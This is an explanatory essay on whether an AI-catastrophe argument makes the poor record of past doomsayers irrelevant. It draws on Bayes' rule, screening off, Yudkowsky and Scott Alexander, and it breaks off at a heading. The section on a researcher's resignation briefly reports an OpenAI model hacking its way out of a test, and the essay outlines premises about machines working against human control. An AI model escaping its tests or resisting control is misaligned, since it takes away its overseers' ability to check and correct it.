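# Does reading an AI risk argument make the track record of past doomsayers irrelevant?

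## The question and the terms it needs

People have warned for decades that artificial intelligence may cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. A common reply is that prophets of doom have nearly always been wrong. People who give this reply need not know how AI systems work or find fault with any step of the warning. They only need to put the warner (a person or group that publicly predicts a catastrophe, or calls one likely enough to act on) into a class of people and check how often that class has been right. Class-based discounting means lowering one's confidence in a warning because of the class its speaker or its argument belongs to. Almost everyone does this. For example, nobody investigates the claims of every person who announces the end of the world. The dispute is about people who have read the argument. Some writers hold that these readers no longer need facts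 about the kind of person who makes it, while others think the track record still counts, perhaps a little and perhaps a great deal.

### The Coxon case

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He had worked at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI for a combined three years. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to an Associated Press report that Fortune ran as *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. In the sentence that critics went on to quote, Coxon was reporting other people's beliefs. He wrote that those building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the ...".

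Colleagues backed Coxon up. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected their replies, including one from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and added that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Coxon said in CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026) that AI is safe for people to use today, but he told CNN that he was scared by the prospect of AI making itself more intelligent.

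Some critics addressed the content of the argument. Gary Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of the AI industry, argued in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that even someone who assumes superintelligent machines will exist and want to take over still has to explain how motive and intelligence would lead to the death of every human. He said he had never seen anyone do this with sophistication, and that Coxon had so far not tried. The science writer Philip Ball (2026) made a similar complaint in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. When CNN asked Coxon for the scenario, Coxon pointed to a recent incident in which an OpenAI model had hacked its way out of a test. Ball thought this answer was very thin, and Hubinger's figure seemed arbitrary to him.

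Other critics cited the track record of past doomsayers. *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026), an editorial on the opinion site Issues & Insights, grouped Coxon with the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the climate activist Greta Thunberg. The site's editors wrote that they would be concerned if they had not heard countless such predictions from experts before. The editorial opens by attributing to Coxon the unqualified claim that AI can kill us all by the end of the decade, and mentions the people who "earnestly believe" it only further down. Later that month, an interviewer asked Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, about the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI causes societal collapse. Huang called such numbers unscientific and said of AI doomers in general, "Their track record is horrible" (Scribner, *Enough predictions*,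 2026).

Critics also questioned the motives behind the warnings. The media scholar Michael Serazio (2026) argued in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning of extinction also advertises the power of the product, while Anthropic and OpenAI are both preparing to go public. He allowed that the risks could still be real. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, combined the argument about motives with the one about track record. Coxon had denied in advance that his posts were a marketing stunt.

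Few of these people kept to one kind of answer. Marcus objected to the attacks on Coxon's character, then harshly criticized "Doomers" as a group. Ball accepted that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, yet according to the line under his headline, most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong. Still, the answers call for different replies. A detailed and credible account of how AI could kill everyone would satisfy Marcus, but it would not address Huang's remark, since only a count of past predictions bears on that.

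The posts also contained little argument. Most of the 100 million people who saw them received testimony that insiders are frightened and that one of them puts the risk above 10%. These readers have almost nothing to go on except who is speaking, so they naturally look to the record of such speakers. Marcus presumes that Coxon relies on something like the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It is harder to say whether the record still matters to someone who has worked through a case like that.

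### Two kinds of base rate

A base rate is a frequency in a group of past cases, and debates about AI risk use the term for two different frequencies. The base rate about warners is the share of warnings from a given class of people that turned out to be right. Someone who says "People who say this have always been wrong" is making a claim about this rate. The base rate of events is how often catastrophes of a given kind happen, whoever predicts them, as in the claim "Nothing like this has ever happened."

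The base rate of events and the base rate about warners can be very different. Any given town sees a total solar eclipse only about once in several centuries, yet astronomers who predict one are right every time. In an invented river town, street preachers have predicted a flood for the coming year fifty times and been right once, so the base rate about these warners is 2%. The river floods in one year out of twenty, so the base rate of events is 5%. A resident who has heard only the preachers and infers from their poor record that the town is safe is mistaken, because how often the river floods doesn't depend on what they say.

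Either number depends on a reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate the rate, and the replies to Coxon show how widely the choice of class can vary. The editors at Issues & Insights grouped him with environmental and population alarmists, Jones with technology executives who promise too much, and Huang with AI doomers. Coxon more or less belongs to all three classes, and each has its own record.

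The base rate of events is hard to use for another reason. No technology has wiped out humanity, but nobody would be around to record it if one had, and a run of survivals gives only a loose upper limit on the danger from a new kind of machine. People who agree about every step of an argument for AI risk may therefore still start with very different estimates of the probability of extinction.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

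Bayes' rule is the standard account of how evidence should change a probability, and it is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19: one case for, nineteen against. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds that the claim is true, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

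Suppose engineers find water seeping under the levee, and that inspectors find such seepage in eight out of ten years that end in a flood and one out of ten years that do not. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.1, or 8. The odds of a flood this year rise from 1:19 to 8:19, a probability of 8/27, or about 30%. On a calmer river that floods once in two hundred years, the same seepage would raise the odds from 1:199 to 8:199, a probability of about 4%.

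This calculation starts with the frequency of floods as the prior probability, which makes a large difference to the result. It does not use the preachers' record at all. An argument could therefore make the base rate about warners irrelevant while the base rate of events still serves as the prior probability of the catastrophe. A reader who concludes from the argument that both base rates can be ignored is making two separate claims, and at most the one about warners is defensible.

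### Screening off

The technical name for the way a piece of evidence can lose its relevance is screening off. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach introduced the idea in *The Direction of Time*, in his work on how to infer that two events have a common cause. Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, states it as two conditions. C screens off B from A when

1. P(A | B) > P(A), so that B taken by itself makes A more probable; and
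2. P(A | B and C) = P(A | C), so that once C is known, B makes no difference to A.

Weatherson's example is a detective who wants to know whether a suspect committed a crime. Let A be that the suspect is guilty, B that the suspect's fingerprints were at the scene, and C that the suspect was at the scene when the crime took place. The fingerprints are evidence of guilt only because they are evidence that the suspect was there. Once the detective knows that the suspect was there when the crime took place, the fingerprints are no further evidence of guilt.

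The example works because the fingerprints are evidence of guilt only because they show that the suspect was in the room. If they had been on the murder weapon, they would also have been evidence that the suspect had handled it, and knowing that the suspect was in the room would not have screened them off.

Another of Weatherson's examples is closer to the case of people who warn of disaster, because it shows how a fact about a person can make that person's group irrelevant. The example concerns an American who voted in the 2008 presidential election and comes from either Massachusetts or Alabama. Coming from Massachusetts is good evidence that the person voted for Barack Obama. But according to the polls Weatherson cites, voters who supported abortion rights chose Obama at roughly the same rate in both states, a little under two to one. Once we know that the voter supported abortion rights,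 knowing the state gives us no further evidence about the vote. It took polling to establish this, and the result could have been different. Weatherson calls it somewhat surprising.

### The strong claim

The position under examination holds that an argument for AI risk stands to the class of its author as presence at the scene stands to fingerprints. Reichenbach's conditions need a little fitting to say so. Membership of a class with a bad record counts, if it counts at all, against the catastrophe, so A has to be the proposition that no catastrophe comes. The comparison is also with the same warning from an unknown speaker. It is not with silence, since even a hopeless forecaster's warning need not make disaster less likely than no warning would. With that understood, the second condition holds for the catastrophe just when it holds for its absence, and the strong claim is

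P(catastrophe | argument, class of warner) = P(catastrophe | argument)

Someone who has read the argument should be equally confident that the catastrophe will happen whether the text came from a street preacher or a panel of engineers.

Bayes' rule puts the disagreement in one place. For someone who takes in the argument and then learns the warner's class,

odds of catastrophe = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the argument × likelihood ratio of the class, given the argument

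Defenders of the strong claim set the last factor at exactly 1, while anyone who thinks a bad track record still counts as evidence after reading the argument sets it below 1. Both sides need the base rate of events, which is part of the prior odds.

The equation can hold even for a weak argument, which might screen off its author's class while leaving the catastrophe about as improbable as before. The equation also does not favour warners, because it removes good reputations along with bad ones. Ball reports that Senator Bernie Sanders cited Hinton's Nobel prize and said one would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts themselves are worried. Someone who uses the strong claim against Huang's remark about track records also has to give up Sanders's appeal to expertise.

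The word "argument" is also ambiguous. It can mean the premises and steps, which are first-order evidence, or evidence about the claim. It can also mean the fact that a hearer has read them and been convinced. This matches Weatherson's main subject, the difference between a person's evidence and the further fact that the person has judged it to support some conclusion. The equation is much easier to defend if "argument" means the premises and steps. If a hearer has only the feeling of being convinced, the warner's class may indicate how often such people convince their readers of falsehoods. That is higher-order evidence, or evidence about how reliably someone, including oneself, has judged the first-order evidence.

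Finally, outweighed evidence is easily mistaken for screened-off evidence. Outweighed evidence still counts, but it is too weak beside stronger evidence to change the verdict much. Weatherson, for another purpose, describes someone who asks ten experts whether a claim is true. Nine say confidently that it is, and the tenth suspects that it is not but can offer no reason that the other nine have not considered. The questioner may reasonably believe the nine, but the tenth expert's doubt still has some weight, and it would begin to matter if seven of the nine withdrew. The fingerprints, in contrast, are screened off once the detective knows that the suspect was present, and they would add nothing even if there were no motive or witnesses. A reader who finds an argument for AI risk overwhelming may not care whether the warner's record is outweighed or screened off, but the difference can change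 the verdict of a reader who finds the argument only fairly good.

There are four competing views of the equation. The first, which Yudkowsky set out in an essay on argument and authority, is that a hearer who has a sound argument can disregard who made it. The second is that a bounded hearer, one without the time, training or ability to check an argument fully, should keep using the base rate for warners even after reading the argument. The third, more conciliatory view is that the argument and the base rate both count, so a strong argument may outweigh a bad record without cancelling it. The fourth, held by some philosophers, is that class statistics are the wrong kind of evidence about a particular claim, which calls for individualized evidence, meaning evidence tied to the case itself.

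## The view that a sound argument makes the speaker irrelevant

The strong claim takes its slogan from an essay that is not about doomsday, *Argument Screens Off Authority* (Yudkowsky, 2007). In it, a listener named Arthur hears two people make equally counterintuitive statements about rocks without giving any reasons. Barry is a famous geologist, and Charles is a fourteen-year-old delinquent with a long arrest record and occasional psychotic episodes. Arthur puts the probability of Barry's statement at 90% and of Charles's at 10%. He then hears two statements about physics. David explains his in detail, with references, while Ernie's explanation depends on several leaps of faith. Both say they have given the best explanation they could give to anyone. Arthur again assigns 90% to David's statement and 10% to Ernie's.

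Authority and argument stop looking like equally strong evidence once Arthur asks for the information missing in each case. Barry and Charles now produce full technical cases, which are equally good, and the references check out. David and Ernie have the same credentials, whether strong or weak. Yudkowsky thinks that David should keep a great advantage over Ernie, while Barry has at best a minor one over Charles. Someone who knows the speaker's authority still wants to hear the argument, but authority adds very little once the argument is fully known.

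### The chain from truth to belief

Yudkowsky accounts for the asymmetry with a causal chain:

truth → argument goodness → expert belief

If a claim is true, good arguments for it tend to exist, and experts who hear those arguments are persuaded by them. When Arthur knows only that Barry believes a claim about the rocks, he has to reason backwards. Barry's belief suggests that a good argument exists, which in turn suggests that the claim is true. Once Arthur knows how good the argument is, Barry's belief tells him nothing more, because in this chain it was evidence about the rocks only through the argument.

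Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all claims of a certain kind are true, that 80% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones have a good argument behind them, and that an expert believes 90% of the claims with a good argument and 10% of those without. If Arthur learns only that the expert believes a claim, he should be 74% confident in it. Reading the argument then takes him to 80% if it is good and down to 20% if it is bad. If he reads the argument first and it is good, he is 80% confident, and he stays at 80% whether he then learns that the expert agrees or disagrees. This is because experts in this model reject well-supported claims by accident, equally often whether the claims are true or false.

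Yudkowsky's example is a sidewalk that has a 90% chance of being slippery when the sprinkler is running. The sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, so someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance at 9%. Someone who knows both that it is night and that the sprinkler is running should stay at 90%, because night makes the sidewalk slippery only by way of the sprinkler. We can't infer this from the two percentages without also knowing how the facts depend on each other, which a causal diagram shows. The formal test for reading independence off such a diagram is d-separation, for which Yudkowsky refers readers to the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

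### Could authority screen off the argument instead?

A commenter under the essay complained that rearranging some of its words would give an equally plausible case that authority screens off evidence. On this view, Yudkowsky believes that evidence comes first because he drew it first in his diagram.

The complaint is partly right. The stories about Arthur describe what a sensible person would think, and the diagram encodes the same opinion, so neither proves it. But given the diagram, "argument screens off authority" and "authority screens off argument" are not interchangeable. In the numerical example, learning about the argument moves Arthur from 74% to either 80% or 20%, even though he already knows what the expert believes. For authority to screen off argument, the expert's belief would have to lie between the truth and the argument in the diagram.

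Another commenter argued that influence usually runs from evidence to expert belief, because we often see experts change their minds in response to evidence and never see the evidence change in response to experts. This reasoning works well for rock samples but less well for written arguments, which people often compose after making up their minds. An experienced physician may see at a glance that a patient is gravely ill and only afterwards look for reasons to put in the notes. The verdict then carries more information than the reasons, and a layperson who knows the verdict may learn nothing more from the notes. Weatherson examines a related principle, that a judgement screens off the evidence behind it. The asymmetry therefore depends on how people in a field arrive at their beliefs, so Yudkowsky's chain fits mathematics well but bedside diagnosis rather badly.

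### From authority to discredit

Yudkowsky's essay is mainly about the advantage of a good reputation, while critics of AI doomers are concerned with the bad reputation of a whole class. His reasoning seems to extend naturally to their case. If a physics degree cannot make up for Ernie's leaps of faith, then belonging to a class of failed prophets should not discredit a good argument. Charles is already close to such a case, since few people belong to less reputable classes, and Yudkowsky still rates him almost level with Barry once both have made equally good arguments.

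Yudkowsky also made a similar argument explicitly in a Cato Institute article, quoted in the post *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information*. He wrote that large numbers of embarrassing people believe in flying saucers, but that this cannot be evidence against aliens unless aliens would suppress flying-saucer cults. The cults are about as probable with aliens as without them, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence*, a LessWrong summary of the same idea by Zack_M_Davis and others, explains that bad reasoning does not reliably produce falsehoods, so one cannot reach the truth just by negating its conclusions.

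The post that quotes Yudkowsky disputes this view, and there could be exceptions to it. If true claims of some kind normally attract competent believers, then a claim of that kind that has attracted only cranks for fifty years is probably false. But that evidence comes from the whole population of believers, and it does not obviously count against claims of AI risk, whose believers include Geoffrey Hinton.

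There is a more serious difficulty in the diagram itself. An expert's belief is an effect of how good the argument is. The class of a warner is not. Nobody has a long history of failed prophecies because the present argument is good or bad. Instead the speaker's habits help to determine what ends up on the page, such as which facts the speaker looked for and which ones the speaker left out. For the text that a hearer actually holds, the diagram is therefore closer to this:

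state of the evidence → argument as presented ← habits of the speaker's class

Yudkowsky's essay contains an example with this structure, although he uses it for another purpose. Two dice are independent, so a 6 on one tells you nothing about the other. But if you know that they add up to 7, a 6 on one means the other is a 1. Knowing the middle node, the sum, makes the dice dependent, whereas knowing the middle node in the chain made the two ends independent. Similarly, someone who has a persuasive text and learns that its writer could have made anything sound persuasive should attribute less of its persuasiveness to the evidence.

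Yudkowsky himself makes this point in *The Bottom Line*, which compares two people writing about which of two sealed boxes contains a diamond. The curious inquirer studies the signs on the boxes and then writes down a conclusion. The clever arguer sells the conclusion to whichever box's owner bids more, and then collects signs that favour it. The arguer's conclusion is therefore evidence only of which owner paid more.

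In the river town, how much a memo should raise the estimated risk of a flood can depend on who wrote it. If a convincing memo from a curious inquirer is as good a sign of a flood as seepage under the levee, it too raises the probability from 5% to about 30%. A clever arguer would make a convincing case in 90% of the years that end in a flood and in 60% of the others, a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. An equally convincing memo from the arguer therefore raises the probability to only about 7%. A resident who can inspect the levee and the river records does not need to know who wrote the memo. Authorship also matters little on subjects where even a gifted advocate cannot make a falsehood convincing, because a convincing case from the arguer is stronger evidence there.

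So the extension must also assume that, once the hearer has examined the argument, the speaker's class gives no further information about what the speaker omitted, how the speaker chose the facts, or whether the steps are as good as they look. *Against Modesty's Bailey*, a blog post that takes Yudkowsky's side against deference, states part of this assumption. It says that a smart person's belief in X can stop being evidence for X once you have thought enough about both X and why that person believes it. Reading the argument covers X, but finding out why the person believes it takes some further inquiry, which for a class of warners includes looking at their record.

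Yudkowsky's rule for debate is weaker. In *Inadequate Equilibria*, which a commenter quotes under *Contra Yudkowsky on Epistemic Conduct for Author Criticism*, he writes that people should first discuss an idea as though it had no author, and only then discuss what is wrong with those who believe it. The editorial that grouped Coxon with Paul Ehrlich and Greta Thunberg broke this rule by starting with the people instead of the argument. But the rule still lets critics bring up the track record once they have dealt with the argument, which would be pointless if the record no longer mattered.

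### The conditions Yudkowsky sets

Yudkowsky's essay reaches a more modest conclusion than its title suggests. He says twice that Arthur must be able to follow the argument. To an Arthur without the technical knowledge, Barry's and Charles's arguments are "just impressive noises", and whether he believes them will depend a great deal on who makes them. The speaker must also have given the whole argument. Ernie's credentials stop mattering because we take his word that he has left nothing out, including any authorities he relied on. A commenter objected that speakers seldom give the whole argument, since what they present is often only a small fraction of what convinced them.

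Even when the hearer understands everything and the speaker holds nothing back, the speaker's authority can still matter for two reasons. Good authorities are more likely to know of counterevidence, and hearing all the evidence a lesser authority considered doesn't make up for what that authority may have missed. Some steps also rest on trained intuition, and a hearer may need the same thirty years of experience as the speaker to judge how strong they are. Yudkowsky therefore accepts that he should give slightly more credence to a statement about probability from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than to the identical statement from himself, but he says that a stronger argument easily overwhelms this difference. Because "algebra trumps authority", he was once able to find a small error in one of Jaynes's books.

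Yudkowsky therefore sets the last factor in the odds equation near 1, but not exactly at 1. How near it should be depends on the case, and "slight" is too confident as a general rule. In the example with the invented experts, Arthur has read a good argument and is 80% confident in the claim. This time the experts also know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out, so they believe 95% of well-argued true claims but only 70% of well-argued false ones. If an expert endorses the claim, Arthur's confidence should rise to about 84%, a small change of the kind Yudkowsky describes. If an expert who has read the same argument rejects the claim, Arthur's confidence should drop to 40%.

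### A proof that a machine has checked

A computer-checked proof meets these conditions almost perfectly. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. This means that multiplying two large n-by-n tables of numbers takes roughly n^2.25 arithmetic operations, and no method can lower the power. Anyone who judged the proof by its source had reasons to doubt it. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that many researchers had expected the answer to be 2. OpenAI had also withdrawn three algebraic geometry manuscripts the month before, after someone found a sign error.

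However, OpenAI had also written out the result in Lean, a system in which a small program called a kernel checks every step of a proof against fixed rules. A separate file states what the proof has to establish. Maier describes it as short and readable. It lists the permitted operations, counts each as one unit, and defines the exponent as the lower limit of the achievable growth rates. A reader who understands this file and trusts the kernel can accept the theorem without following the 111-page paper or trusting OpenAI. On 5 December the website Go Check Yourself published *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026). The site's team had compiled about 258,000 lines of the proof without running any of OpenAI's build scripts, and two separate kernels accepted it with no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

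The experts' expectations and OpenAI's sign error now add no further evidence about this theorem, though they still matter elsewhere. Maier treats the withdrawn manuscripts as a reason to give the formalized results more weight than the unformalized ones, where a reader still depends on whoever did the algebra. Screening off should work this way, with a bad record counting against a paper only when no one can check the work without relying on the author.

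Even here, the speaker is not quite irrelevant. The paper's main theorem allows division and the Lean version does not, though Maier notes that Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that this makes no difference to the exponent over infinite number systems. Someone who wants the paper's exact bound for each size of table still has to read the mathematics in the ordinary way. Anyone who has not run the software also has to trust the people who ran it.

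A mathematical proof can make its source nearly irrelevant even if no machine has checked it. In October, OpenAI published the faster method, which showed that matrix multiplication with exponent 9/4 is achievable. Later that month, the computer scientist Amir Shpilka (2026) gave his own account of the argument in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. Someone who can follow Shpilka's version has little reason to care where the idea came from.

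An argument for AI catastrophe is different, because most of the disagreement is about its premises. A typical version has four: developers will build machines far more capable than people, training will not reliably give these machines the aims their developers intend, machines with other aims will work against human control, and people will fail to stop them. Someone could formalize the argument in Lean and confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises, but hardly anybody disputes that. Two readers can accept the logic and still disagree widely about the conclusion. If each premise is judged assuming the earlier ones are true, a reader who gives each one 90% gets about 66% for the whole argument, while a reader who gives each one 60% gets about 13%.

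Missing counterevidence is also a practical problem for such arguments. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critical post on Yudkowsky's forecasts, discusses the older debate about a fast take-off, in which AI would rise very rapidly to far beyond human ability. It argues that the case for a fast take-off had significant gaps in the early and mid-2000s because its defenders had not yet addressed many possible counterarguments. When other people later published arguments for a slower take-off, a number of readers moved toward that view. The post does not say that fast take-off is now discredited. But a careful reader in 2005 could have followed every step of the case for it and still not known what was missing, so it would have been useful to know whether the people making the case tended to claim more than their evidence supported.

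### The coffee argument

Many people who accept Yudkowsky's view also think that the track record is poor evidence to begin with. In the forum post *Memetic Judo #1*, for example, the point about failed doomsday prophets is valid but weak, a heuristic for people who do not know any better and should go and look at the arguments. (The same post then offers the worries of Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell as a reason for concern. A reader who has looked at the arguments would have to set these aside too.)

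In a 2024 essay, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander criticized what he called the "coffeepocalypse" argument. Someone had posted a thread about historical fears of coffee, concluding that AI would turn out to be safe, as coffee had. Alexander had seen the same argument many times, usually with overpopulation or global cooling in place of coffee, and could not understand how it was supposed to work. He compared it to saying that a foolish person once denied that halibut are fish, that this person was wrong, and that AI is therefore also a kind of fish. He spent most of the essay looking for a better argument behind the coffee one.

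People who cite failed predictions of doom may mean that most technologies do not go wrong. But they make the same argument about overpopulation and global cooling, which are not technologies. Or they may mean that the world has never ended, so prophecies of doom have a terrible record. Alexander replies that the usual examples were not predictions that everyone would die. If predictions that a great many people will die count, he says, plenty have come true, and he lists the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS. Neither reading explains why the argument mentions coffee.

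He then considers whether the example might be an existence proof, meant only to show that people can be wrong about such things. He notices that his own side uses similar examples. Russell likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Alexander once found this a helpful warning against being too sure that superintelligence is impossible. He now thinks a single case refutes only someone who claims complete certainty, and few people do.

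The example might instead be meant to remind listeners of everything they know about moral panics that came to nothing. Alexander grants that there were many, but people also took many dangers too lightly, including tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin. To use the reminder properly, a speaker would have to show that needless panics are more common than neglected dangers, which he places somewhere between "nobody has done it" and "impossible in principle". He admits that insisting on such proof would rule out more than 90% of ordinary discussion.

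Alexander's last reconstruction treats the coffee story as one modest piece of evidence among many, like citing Russia's good tanks to argue that it will win its war against Ukraine. How much such evidence should count depends on how the speaker found it. If the speaker went looking for facts that favour Russia, the tanks show only that Russia is ahead in at least one of perhaps a hundred respects, which everybody could have guessed. If the speaker came across the fact by chance, it counts a little. Similarly, a coffee story from an unbiased survey of past worries would be a random data point, but Alexander doubts that one such point would mean much beside everything else we know about what is dangerous.

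These objections work against the coffee example, but they are much weaker against a base rate for warners calculated from a fair sample. Suppose a person's experience of past warnings is equivalent to twenty cases, two of which were right, so they expect 10% of such warnings to be right. One more false alarm lowers the figure to about 9.5%, and Alexander is correct that this hardly matters. A fair sample of a hundred further warnings, of which two were right, would lower it to about 3.3%. Alexander's reasoning about the tanks implies that such a sample should count, because nobody picked the cases to make a point.

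Alexander's objection to the larger claim is that nobody has established the rate of false alarms. This objection rests on the evidence available to him, and counts of past false alarms could overturn it. His comparison between panics and neglected dangers also mixes the base rate of disasters with the base rate of warners being right. Tobacco counts in warners' favor, because doctors warned about it and were right. A disaster that nobody foresaw raises the base rate of disasters but doesn't affect the record of warners.

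Someone with a good count of past warnings could therefore agree with nearly everything in Alexander's essay and still discount the next one. Only an argument like Yudkowsky's would give them a reason to stop, and only if they can check the case for AI risk well enough to do without the count. Alexander does not assume that everyone can. In an earlier essay on what he calls epistemic learned helplessness, he defended people who refuse to be persuaded by arguments they can't assess.

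## The view that a hearer who cannot check should keep the base rate

Alexander wrote *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, which he reposted in 2019, after a friend complained that most people lack the basic skill of believing arguments. The friend thought people should accept the conclusion of any valid argument they hear, however unwelcome. Alexander agreed at first, but a few hours later he decided that this was a terrible idea.

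When Alexander was young he used to read pseudohistory, and he considers Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos* a good example of the best of it. The book seemed so obviously correct that he could hardly bring himself to look for rebuttals. When he did read them, they seemed so obviously correct that he felt stupid for having believed Velikovsky. Then the replies to the rebuttals convinced him again, and he switched sides several more times. He stopped mainly because he read other cranks. Some were almost as gifted as Velikovsky, and all of them had evidence he could not answer, but their theories could not all be true. Noah's Flood could not be a folk memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. Since he did not want to spend thirty years studying the Near East, he now accepts what professors of archaeology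 believe. If someone insists on showing him a good new argument about the Early Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes complete sense but won't change his mind.

He learned from the other cranks that he often found false theories convincing, which he could not have learned from the rebuttals. While he swung between Velikovsky and the critics, he knew that he had been wrong at some point but not when. A reader who finds four theories convincing, when at most one can be true, has made at least three mistakes, and can know this without knowing any ancient history.

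### What being convinced is worth

Alexander gives the Bayesian version in a parenthesis. If a false argument would sound just as convincing to him as a true one, its convincingness is no evidence either way, and he should stick with his prior. In odds form,

odds after being convinced = odds before × P(convinced | claim true) / P(convinced | claim false)

If a hearer would find the argument convincing 80% of the time whether or not its conclusion is true, being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

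The evidence in this equation is a fact about the reader, but the strong claim needs the evidence to be the argument's premises and steps. Suppose a resident of the river town who knows nothing about levees reads a technical memo about them and is persuaded. The resident has learned only that the memo persuades people who know nothing about levees, so the writer's track record is as relevant as it was before.

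A ratio of exactly 1 is an extreme case, but a moderately gullible reader is not much better off when the base rate is low. If one warning in fifty is right, the odds start at 1 to 49. A reader who finds 80% of the correct warnings and 20% of the mistaken ones convincing has a ratio of 4, which raises the probability from 2% to about 7.5%. To reach even odds, this reader would have to find only about 1.6% of the mistaken warnings convincing.

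The reader also needs a prior to keep. In the river town, the flood records provide one, but nobody has comparable records of machines taking over. A reader who cannot judge the argument that machines might take over has little to go on except how similar warnings have turned out and what informed people think.

Keeping a prior does not justify everything that Alexander says he would do. He would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the new argument about the Bronze Age is right, but a likelihood ratio of 1 only means that his prior should stay the same, so 5% remains 5%. The difference between 5% and zero hardly matters for ancient chronology, but a 5% chance of human extinction would be alarming.

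Alexander trusts his own reason in most cases, and applies the policy only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He thinks the average uneducated person should be much more cautious, because any politician or dishonest businessman could otherwise talk them into anything. But his cleverest friends also ignore some arguments that they can't refute, including one for human extinction. According to the anthropic doomsday argument, our place in the order of all human births suggests that humanity probably does not have long left. Alexander has never heard a coherent refutation of it, and has never met anyone who fully accepts it and lives accordingly.

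In *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, the philosopher Jeremy Fantl defends the bolder position that in many ordinary situations you can know a counterargument is misleading even after you have spent time on it, found every step compelling and failed to find the flaw. For example, everyone knows that things move, even people who cannot find the mistake in Zeno's proof that nothing does. But this requires knowing beforehand that the conclusion is false, and hardly anyone has comparable knowledge that far more capable machines would be harmless. So a reader who cannot fault the argument for AI risk cannot set it aside for Fantl's reason, though Alexander's may still apply.

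### Why the ratio may be low for warnings of catastrophe

Arguments that reach the public have usually been retold many times. Authors drop the versions that don't work, and readers share the ones they find compelling. This selection can make a reader's being convinced much weaker evidence that a claim is true. Suppose a single presentation convinces a reader 60% of the time when the claim is true and 20% of the time when it is false, a ratio of 3. The advocates of every claim then write ten versions, try them on similar readers, and publish the most effective one. If the versions succeed or fail independently, at least one of the ten works for nearly all the true claims and for 89% of the false ones. The ratio falls to about 1.1, although the reader's judgement is no worse than before.

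Alexander says that people who have spent their whole lives honing their arguments can easily out-argue him. Defenders of the case for AI risk have had more than twenty years to hone theirs, and they did so partly by answering objections, which can make an argument sounder as well as more persuasive. A layperson should therefore read little into how coherent the finished case is, though the honing doesn't show that the case is bad.

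Selection also affects who finishes reading. In the LessWrong discussion of *But Have They Engaged with the Arguments?*, one commenter complains that critics of AI risk engaged with the arguments badly. Another accepts this as some evidence for the arguments but insists there is a selection effect. People who find the opening chapter absurd seldom read the rest of the book, so agreement among those who have studied the whole case partly reflects who was willing to continue. A reader can try to correct for this by looking up the best replies, which takes only minutes after so many years of public debate. But Alexander did the same with Velikovsky and found the replies just as convincing.

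A long argument also gives the reader more chances to go wrong. If the reader judges each step correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of judging every step correctly is about 60% for ten steps (0.95^10) and about 36% for twenty. A reader who feels certain of every step can still have misjudged one. Multiplying the probabilities of the four premises in the case for AI catastrophe doesn't account for this risk, because it gives the probability of the conclusion for someone who has already judged the premises well.

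The 60% figure understates how reliable many readers would be, because not every misjudged step undermines the conclusion. The reader may accept a weak step that the argument doesn't need or that could easily be repaired. If only a quarter of misjudgements would undermine the conclusion, the reader gets through ten steps without such a mistake about 88% of the time. Errors may also cluster. Someone who knows no statistics might misjudge four steps in one argument and none in the next, and would then get through more than 60% of ten-step arguments without any mistakes.

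Some conclusions also have several independent arguments behind them. If three arguments each have a 60% chance of being sound, there is a 94% chance that at least one is. Clustered errors weaken this reply, because a reader who knows no statistics may misjudge all three arguments for the same reason. The usual case for AI catastrophe also needs all four of its premises, so more evidence that training fails to give machines the intended aims does not show that people will be unable to stop them. The 95% figure is invented, and only experiments on how well people judge arguments could replace it with a real one.

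### Hardwig and Huemer on thinking for oneself

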